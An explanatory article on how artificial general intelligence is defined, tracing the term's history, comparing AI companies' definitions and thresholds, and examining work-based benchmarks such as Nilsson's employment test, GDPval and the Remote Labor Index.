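# Defining Artificial General Intelligence: The Competing Criteria and How They Are Tested

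## Where the term came from and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability at or above roughly the human level. Several AI companies name it as their goal, but neither they nor the researchers who study it have agreed on a definition. Some definitions are based on the paid work a system could do, others on the mental abilities it shares with people or how quickly it learns something new. The same system can therefore meet one definition and fail another. As Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but by others they still lack essential faculties.

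### The origin of the term

The earliest known use of the term is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argued that self-replicating factories and fully automated armies would make any balance between rival states unstable. By advanced artificial general intelligence, Gubrud meant machines that at least equal the human brain in complexity and speed, that can gather general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle, because he thought that people, who tire, make mistakes and resist orders, limit how fast a state can arm.

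This definition is mainly about usefulness in work. The clause about complexity and speed doesn't fit well with the rest, since a machine simpler than a brain might still run the mine. Gubrud also saw a problem with treating the human level as the endpoint. A machine that only matched human reasoning would probably already be ahead of people, because it would need no rest and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it read as more abstract than the original.

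The term spread by a different route. In the early 2000s, two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but the philosopher John Searle had used that phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new term also echoed psychology's "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

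Accounts of the date differ. Goertzel puts the exchange in "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. In a podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel dated the start of the book to "around 2001 or two" and thought the suggestion came from either Legg or Peter Voss, another AI researcher on the same email list. DeepMind credits Legg without qualification on the page for its podcast episode *The road to AGI*.

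In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) said they were naming a body of work that had no name. In the definition that Burnell and colleagues quote from the book, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems it knew nothing about when it was built. Gubrud's systems also acquire knowledge, but he judged them by the jobs they could take over, whereas the 2007 definition makes learning a separate requirement. A program built with every present-day skill would not meet this definition if it could not learn new ones.

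### Generality and level of performance

The editors defined their subject by contrast with what they called narrow AI, meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or algebra. According to the opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, general intelligence was the original focus of the whole AI field, but most researchers had given it up because it proved so hard. One of the chapter's examples is the General Problem Solver, an early program that broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules could deal with them. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but Pennachin and Goertzel did not count these as general problems because the program learned nothing.

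Others shared their complaint. According to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an overview on a Temple University website, AI had become a set of loosely related subfields without a common foundation, and calls for research on general-purpose systems returned between about 2004 and 2007. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that separated colleagues with a serious goal from those without one. She points out that many of the narrow goals, including game-playing, later helped advance the field.

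Musser uses two examples to show that a system's level of intelligence is independent of its generality. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any human being but does nothing else. Early large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, could barely stay coherent, but a user could ask them for almost anything, such as a poem, a sum or a summary. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google accepts that a weak system can be general, and argues that AGI arrived with language models because the set of things one can ask of them is open-ended. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the AGI community, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first.

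The dispute is partly about whether "general" refers to the breadth of a system's abilities or to their level. Goertzel and others in the founding group expected machines to pass through the human level on the way to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond people's in virtually every domain, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Most serious proposals, such as Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, set requirements for both breadth and level, because breadth alone would count clumsy early chatbots as AGI and level alone would count calculators.

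Generality comes in degrees. Pennachin and Goertzel considered human intelligence "not all that general" because people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract and much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. Complete generality exists only in mathematical theory. AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, could in principle cope with any computable environment, but it would need infinite computing power, as Goertzel says in the AI Podcast Clips interview. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further. She told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems require different abilities and some of these abilities conflict. For example, young children learn fast and plan badly, and she thinks the two are connected. Her objection is stronger against treating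 general intelligence as a single quantity than against a definition that lists separate abilities and requires a certain level in each.

### Five choices in one short sentence

Many people would accept "AI that can do anything a person can" as a plain definition of AGI. Turning it into an operational criterion, one that two judges could apply and get the same answer, requires five choices: what to count, which humans to compare with, how to combine many scores into one verdict, what belongs to the system being tested, and who judges.

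Even "AI" is ambiguous. It may refer to a model, which is the trained network alone, or to a system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software. That software includes the harness, which runs the model on a task and passes it inputs, tools and stored context. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system because developers often keep its inner workings secret, its parts may be hard to separate, and a model's score on its own is a poor guide to how the product will perform in use. They acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

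Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web, a question about a historical event tests its ability to search rather than its memory. One proposed minimum safeguard is to give the human participants the same tools. The harness can also have a large effect on scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that a player has to work out without instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Both figures are correct, so anyone who sets a pass mark between them has to specify which harness counts.

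A definition must settle what "do" covers. It could mean doing jobs, passing school-type tests, having separate mental abilities or learning quickly, and each choice gives a different list of tasks. A definition must also settle whether physical tasks count. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car, and a later proposal, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that an AGI should be able to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, so a machine needed fewer abilities to qualify.

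Whatever the choice, testers have to express it as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark may not measure the ability it is said to measure, which researchers call a problem of construct validity. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do much else that lawyers do, but Mitchell warns that the same inference does not hold for a machine, which may be repeating material from its training data. Burnell and colleagues would therefore keep test items private and test each ability with several kinds of task, so that a quirk of one format does not determine the result.

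A usable criterion for what an AI system "can" do must also specify how many attempts are allowed and what share must succeed, because AI systems do not always give the same answer twice. A system that solves a problem on one attempt in ten can solve it in one sense, but not reliably.

A definition that compares a machine with "a person" must also specify which people it means. Researchers need a human baseline, which is the scores of a specified group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. They can then report the machine's result as a percentile, the share of that group that scores below it. A system that outscores 90 people in a group of 100 is at the 90th percentile, and the median is the 50th. The same score can fall at different percentiles in different groups. For example, a score on a tax law test that is higher than those of 90% of adults might be near the bottom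 among tax lawyers. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because many real-world tasks draw on abilities that schooling develops.

Human baselines also change over time. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that high-school students who pass calculus do what was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but he does not conclude that the students are more intelligent. "A person" can also mean either one person or people in general. Matching everything a particular adult can do is a far lower standard than matching everything that at least one human can do. The higher standard would include the abilities of the best surgeon, translator and mathematician together, and no individual has ever met it.

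The word "anything" decides how to combine the scores, or fails to. Suppose that a system has percentile scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ on ten abilities, with 95 on nine of them and 5 on the tenth. Two obvious rules give opposite verdicts if the pass mark is the median:

- average: (*s*₁ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10 = (9 × 95 + 5) / 10 = 86, a pass;
- minimum: the lowest of the ten scores = 5, a fail.

Averaging lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another. The minimum rule prevents this and is closer to the literal sense of "anything", although many people with uneven talents would fail it too. Burnell and colleagues prefer to report the ten percentiles as a profile, and they treat a score below the median on even one ability as a sign of significant weakness. Whatever the rule for combining scores, every benchmark is only a sample of what people can do, because no complete list exists, and whoever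 chooses the sample affects the result.

The sentence does not mention a judge. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. The field's founders did not set up such an authority. In their introduction to a later collection on the foundations of AGI, Wang and Goertzel treat the precise definition as part of the field's subject matter, which different theoretical approaches may settle differently. That position is reasonable for research but harder to apply in law. Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". Leaving the definition open also allows announcements that nobody can check. In September 2026, the chief executive of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI said that AGI had arrived or was arriving with GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society pointed out that neither of them specified a definition,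 a test or a threshold.

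## What the AI companies say they mean by AGI

The best-known company definition comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter includes no test for AGI. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described OpenAI's goal as making machines smarter than people, which is a different idea. OpenAI's own staff also varied the wording. In testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, Clark (2018), then the company's strategy and communications director, said its goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits humanity.

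In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the company's mission in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, defining AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page introducing OpenAI to the public, used the same words. OpenAI also kept the different definition in its Charter, so it had two at once.

### Where OpenAI's two definitions come apart

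A collection of several hundred specialised programs could meet the Charter definition, because the definition refers to "systems" in the plural. One program might drive lorries, another process insurance claims and another write routine software, each working unattended and doing its job better than the people who used to do it. Together they would cover jobs that earn 60% of all wages. But none would be generally smarter than a person, since each could do only its own job, and a new program would have to be built whenever a new occupation appeared.

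It may well be true that most jobs involve problems nobody foresaw, and that a program that cannot handle them will not outperform people who can. But this is a prediction about work, and the Charter definition does not include it.

The reverse case would be a hypothetical adviser that reasons and learns better than any person on any subject but only answers questions. It starts nothing on its own, and it cannot operate a machine or wash a patient. It meets the 2023 definition because it is generally smarter than humans. It fails the Charter definition because it is not highly autonomous and because people still do most of the paid work, though with much better advice.

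Both definitions also leave their main words open to interpretation. "Most" could refer to jobs, tasks, hours or pay. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 earn $20,000 a year and 40 earn $50,000. A system that outperforms all of the 60 and none of the 40 covers most of the jobs (60%) but only 37.5% of the pay ($1.2 million of $3.2 million). The system's share can also fall without the system getting worse, if the 60 workers move into new jobs that it cannot do.

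The Charter does not specify whether "economically valuable" work includes manual work or unpaid work such as caring for a relative. If manual work counts, a system without a robot body will struggle to reach "most". "Outperform" could mean better results or the same results for less money, and the humans in the comparison could be average workers or the best in each trade. "Highly autonomous" could describe a system that works for an afternoon without supervision or one that chooses its own projects. In the 2023 wording, "generally" could mean "across the whole range" or only "on the whole", which allows exceptions.

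In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues discussed systems far beyond AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and produce as much as one of the largest corporations. If a system that beats experts in most domains counts as superintelligence, then AGI should be lower, perhaps at the level of a capable non-expert. But the Charter's AGI can also naturally be read as a system that beats experts in most domains.

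### The five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a scale for measuring its progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the names of the levels, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* supplies some of the detail:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation;
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools;
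3. Agents, which can spend several days taking actions for a user;
4. Innovators, which can help with invention;
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2, but they did not mark AGI anywhere on the scale. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI would arrive at level 4, level 5 or some unannounced level 6. This is harder to answer because the 2023 text on superintelligence places an AI with the output of a large corporation beyond AGI, while Bloomberg describes the levels as steps towards AGI.

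Altman wanted the five-level scale to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI, and hoped it would give a more specific idea of progress. In an interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, in January 2025, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would apply it to each of the levels. The aim is sensible, but the levels are hardly more specific than the term. Only level 2 includes a human comparison, and an "organization" could be any size, from a village bakery to an oil company. Axios suggested that the companies "might just be transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another".

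The order of the levels is also doubtful. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, has helped biologists make discoveries, which is close to level 4, but it cannot hold a conversation. *Misnaming and other issues*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the levels are superhuman from early on. A program with doctorate-level skill in many subjects already exceeds any person in speed and recall, and one that produces innovations no human has managed might count as superintelligent.

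### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In interviews in 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans have", because, he argued, the human mind is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. This is a high standard, because it includes what the most gifted people have done. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that testers could run a system through tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then give a few hundred leading experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. He would also want signs of real invention, such as arriving at Einstein's theory of relativity from the physics known in 1900. These proposals are informal and have no pass marks, but they go further towards a test than anything in OpenAI's two definitions.

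His co-founder Shane Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel, sets a lower bar. By "minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. In a DeepMind podcast in December 2025, he distinguished it from "full AGI", which would also cover the achievements of exceptional people. A minimal AGI would not need to compose a good symphony, but it would need to be able to learn a simple new task over a few days, since nearly everyone can. DeepMind's blog post *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (April 2025) is looser still, requiring AGI to at least match humans at "most" cognitive tasks. DeepMind has therefore used three different thresholds, and the blog post's would admit a system with a serious gap that Legg's rules out.

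Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he called AGI an imprecise term and complained of its science-fiction baggage and hype. His preferred term is close to the one Clark used in Congress before he co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others. Amodei describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and it works on its own for days or weeks at a task, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body but can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

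The description specifies several things that the Charter does not, such as physical work and the length of unsupervised tasks. But it includes no test, and "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is hard to measure because the prize rewards a discovery, not a test score. Whether millions of copies can run depends on how many chips the owner has, so the same model could qualify only when it runs in a large data centre.

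Powerful AI is not simply a higher level of Legg's minimal AGI. A system that was brilliant at science and programming but poor at judging what other people are thinking might meet Amodei's description, because he asks for "most relevant fields". It would fail Legg's, because most people can do what it cannot. A system that matched an ordinary adult at everything would meet Legg's description but not Amodei's.

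### The turn to superintelligence

Meta, Microsoft and xAI have put less effort into defining AGI, and all three now prefer the term "superintelligence". When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2024 that the company was working towards general intelligence, he told The Verge that he had no short definition and that breadth of ability mattered most to him. In a public letter in July 2025, he wrote instead about "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which he also did not define. Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, reports that Meta had put Alexandr Wang in charge of its Superintelligence Labs and Microsoft had set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman.

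Microsoft researchers found "sparks of AGI" in OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, according to Scientific American. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later dismissed AI companies' claims to have reached AGI as benchmark hacking and said he would look for much faster economic growth. Microsoft's new team is aiming for "humanist superintelligence", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Suleyman's November 2025 essay describes this as very advanced AI that always serves people, tends to focus on particular domains such as medicine, and has limited autonomy. Such a system might be neither general nor highly autonomous, so it could be far better than doctors at diagnosis and still not meet any definition of AGI that OpenAI or DeepMind has offered.

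In April 2024, Elon Musk of xAI predicted AGI within about two years, if AGI meant AI smarter than the smartest human. Das gives nearly the same definition as the usual meaning of superintelligence, so what Musk called AGI is roughly what others call superintelligence. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since taken up the term superintelligence. Musk has announced that it will become SpaceXSI, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Альтман отказался переименовывать OpenAI в OpenSI* (2026).

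| Company and source | Date | Wording | What it counts | Human comparison | Test named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | 2018 | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Work | "Humans", unspecified | No |
| OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond* | 2023 | "generally smarter than humans" | Intelligence | "Humans", unspecified | No |
| OpenAI, five levels, as in Bloomberg | 2024 | Chatbots to Organizations; AGI not marked | Kinds of activity | A person with a doctorate, at level 2 only | No |
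| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | 2025 | "all the cognitive capabilities humans have" | Cognitive abilities | Humans at their best | Informally: many tasks, then expert scrutiny |
| Google DeepMind, Legg | 2025 | "minimal AGI": the cognitive things people can typically do | Cognitive abilities | A typical person | Informally: similar checks |
| Anthropic, Amodei | 2024 | "powerful AI" | Expertise, autonomy, speed and number of copies | Nobel Prize winners, in most relevant fields | No |
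| Meta, Zuckerberg | 2025 | "personal superintelligence" | Not defined | None | No |
| Microsoft, Suleyman | 2025 | "humanist superintelligence" | Advanced ability in service of people, often in one domain | None fixed | No |
| xAI, Musk | 2024 | AGI as smarter than the smartest human | Intelligence | The smartest individual | No |

### Altman's changing view of the term

OpenAI's usage has changed more often than its rivals'. In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, Altman said that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and the interviewer would probably disagree even about the year. In January 2025, he called the term sloppy and also wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". According to *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’*, he added that the company was starting to aim beyond it.

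By the middle of that year he was playing the question down. AI Magazine (2025) quotes him as saying that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", because people define it differently and even one person's definition varies. It also reports that he thought whether somebody declared victory in 2026 or 2028 mattered much less than whether progress continued at the same rate. *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025) reports that he told CNBC in August that AGI was "not a super useful term". His reasons included that companies were using several definitions, and that a definition based on the share of the world's work would keep shifting as the work changed. The second reason is a fair criticism of his own company's Charter. Later he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", as Windows Central put it in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*.

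OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026 as *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), mention AGI only twice and do not define it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also noted the reduced emphasis. But six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set OpenAI the goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" and wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. AGI here is a tool that a person owns, which is hard to reconcile with defining it as systems that outperform people at most paid work.

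In August 2026, a year after calling the term not very useful, Altman told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports that he associated AGI especially with the ability to invent new things. That ability is level 4 of the 2024 scale, and the Charter does not mention it. Mark Chen, the head of research, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae rightly treats this figure as an internal estimate, since no scale exists for measuring it.

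By October the preferred word was superintelligence. The week before, President Trump had signed an order to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" in federal terminology. According to *Альтман отказался переименовывать OpenAI в OpenSI*, Altman said the new term described the abilities of current systems more accurately, though he expected the public to keep saying AI. On 30 November, however, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which treats superintelligence as something the industry is still approaching and might have to refuse to build.

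### Who benefits from vague wording

The simplest criticism of the term AGI is that it is marketing. Gopnik told Scientific American that it is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, came to the same view after Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Amodei has also called AGI a marketing term, although his own phrase, "a country of geniuses", is also effective marketing.

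Goldman criticized the five levels more specifically, writing that outsiders could not tell how close OpenAI was to AGI and that this "may be exactly the point". A company on the verge of level 2 looks competitive without alarming anyone, and at the time OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had arrived, which would have limited Microsoft's rights to the technology. OpenAI therefore had a motive for keeping the threshold unclear, but that does not show that anyone chose the wording for that reason.

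Companies also drew suspicion for dropping the term. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, contrasted Altman's doubts about the term with his confidence a few months earlier. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Fortune that calling AGI an unhelpful term let a company "steer clear of regulation" while continuing to build more powerful models. Critics therefore accuse the companies of hype for using the term and evasion for avoiding it. Both accusations can be true of the same company, because without a fixed definition it can use or drop the term as it suits.

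The companies' main defence is that ability grows gradually. OpenAI's 2023 post had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and if that is right, any exact threshold is partly arbitrary. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive on a particular day, but a weaker reason for having no thresholds, since the law sets a blood alcohol limit for driving even though blood alcohol also rises gradually.

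OpenAI's text of November 2026 comes close to accepting this. It proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, with shared thresholds that a developer may pass only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. As a basis for the thresholds, alongside other evaluations, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains perplexity as a measure of how well a language model predicts text. For a text of *N* words (in practice, *N* words and word fragments), the formula is

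perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better.

OpenAI says that it is publishing its own figures despite their competitive sensitivity, which suggests that it does not always prefer vagueness. It would also benefit from common standards, because rivals could not then overtake it while it paused for safety work. The larger problem is that perplexity can rank models on the same text but is a weak basis for comparing them with people, who are poor at predicting the next token. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that even small language models of the time beat people at this task. Machines passed the human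 level on this measure years ago, so it cannot show on its own how much smarter than people a system is.

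## Judging AGI by paid work

The Charter's standard is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. To measure this, someone must choose a sample of that work, have a machine do it and compare the results with what people produce. The best-known proposal for doing so predates the Charter by thirteen years.

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". Machines would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces the passage in which he explained the scoring. Progress towards human-level AI is the fraction of jobs that machines can perform acceptably:

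score = jobs that machines perform acceptably / all jobs on the list.

He took his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of job classifications. His sample of 22 includes computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide.

"Acceptably" is a lower standard than the Charter's "outperform", because a machine only has to be good enough to keep the job. The test is still hard because it covers so many jobs. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranked it as more demanding than the coffee test and Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree as other students do. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that his test was too difficult. His answer was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those jobs. But he wrote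 of "AI programs" in the plural, so his test, like the Charter, would admit a collection of specialised programs.

The formula also gives every job title the same weight, so a geographer counts as much as a retail salesperson, although far more people work in retail sales. And it needs a way to judge what is acceptable. An early attempt, the OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, relied on experts' opinions of how well AI could do 13 tasks from the practical exams that people take to qualify for six occupations. The experts rated AI well on basic reasoning and language and poorly on nuanced or physically intricate work, but they found some task descriptions ambiguous and had trouble comparing machine skill with human skill. In late 2025, two groups of researchers tested AI systems by having them do the work.

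### GDPval: comparing single pieces of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) drew its occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it selected the occupations with the highest total pay among those where the work was mostly digital. GPT-4o labeled each occupation's tasks, as listed in a US government database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the 44 selected occupations, out of more than 800, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

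Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then drew on their own work to write 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes some of them. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a price spreadsheet. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

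For the main results, Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more anonymous pieces of work, which takes over an hour per comparison. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties the human professional's. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's name sometimes appeared in its work. The graders agreed with each other in 71% of cases.

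In the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, and GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting 71%. These figures include ties. If "outperform" means doing better, only wins should count. GPT-5.2 Pro then falls to 60% and GPT-5.2 to 50%, and 50% is not quite "most". Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because on some tasks a good human answer leaves little room for improvement. That makes sense for judging usefulness, but it is closer to Nilsson's standard than to the Charter's.

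### The Remote Labor Index: finishing whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of freelance projects built by the data company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Scale AI chose freelancing because each project is self-contained, with a clear brief and a price. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on the platform Upwork and removed those that involve physical labour, need a long wait before anyone can judge the result, or produce something a grader cannot easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They bought past projects from freelancers, added some from elsewhere, discarded the unsuitable ones and ended with 240 projects in 23 categories. The work includes product animations, architectural plans, music and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost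 $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects are very large.

Each AI system gets the brief and the client's files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreeing is easy when nearly all the AI work is bad, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as that work becomes more complex.

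The best system in the first round, the agent Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or empty files in 17.6%. Some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

Within nine months, the best score had risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, had quoted 16.1% for Fable 5 from the same update, a negligible difference.

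Part of the increase may come from better testing conditions. In the first round, systems had an hour per project and, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a budget of $30. By July they had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, still scored only about 4% with a longer time limit and more software. The newer models are probably better too, but the sixfold rise does not measure that improvement alone.

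### Why one model can score 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons, while its best result on the Scale Labs leaderboard for the Remote Labor Index is 2.5%. It ran at its highest effort setting on GDPval and at medium effort on the Remote Labor Index, but that difference can hardly explain a gap of nearly 70 percentage points.

Brand and Burnham suggest that the freelance projects take people longer and that AI systems are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. The evidence for the first explanation is mixed. Models win less often on longer GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the freelance projects. Current models finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. Models also struggle with short tasks on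 APEX-Agents, a third benchmark in Brand and Burnham's review. Its banking, consulting and legal tasks take professionals about two hours each, and the best score was 30%. Its makers deliberately made the tasks difficult for models and mixed in irrelevant files.

The kind of work seems to matter more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that produce a text or an office document. The Remote Labor Index leans towards multimedia, partly because graders had to be able to judge the product by looking or listening. A model that writes well but draws badly will do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index. The Index's projects also tend to have several parts. One client wanted a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A serious fault in any of these could make the system fail the whole project.

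The grading explains less than one might expect, since evaluators on both benchmarks compare the machine's work with a professional's. GDPval may be stricter in one respect, because it counts a usable report as a loss if the human's is slightly better. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work "acceptable but subpar".

Each percentage describes one sample of work, and the two samples barely overlap, so neither is an estimate of how much of the economy AI can do.

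### Counting tasks, hours or wages

Even with a perfect sample, "most work" needs a unit. Suppose that a small town's work for one week looks like this:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Hours per task | Total hours | Hourly pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office administration | 600 | 1 | 600 | $20 | $12,000 |
| Care and cleaning | 300 | 4 | 1,200 | $15 | $18,000 |
| Specialist advice | 100 | 2 | 200 | $200 | $40,000 |
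| Total | 1,000 | | 2,000 | | $70,000 |

A program that outperforms people only at office administration covers 60% of the tasks, but 30% of the hours and 17% of the pay. A robot that outperforms people only at care and cleaning covers 30% of the tasks, 60% of the hours and 26% of the pay. A program that outperforms people only at specialist advice covers 10% of the tasks, 10% of the hours and 57% of the pay. Each outperforms people at "most" work by one measure and falls well short by the other two.

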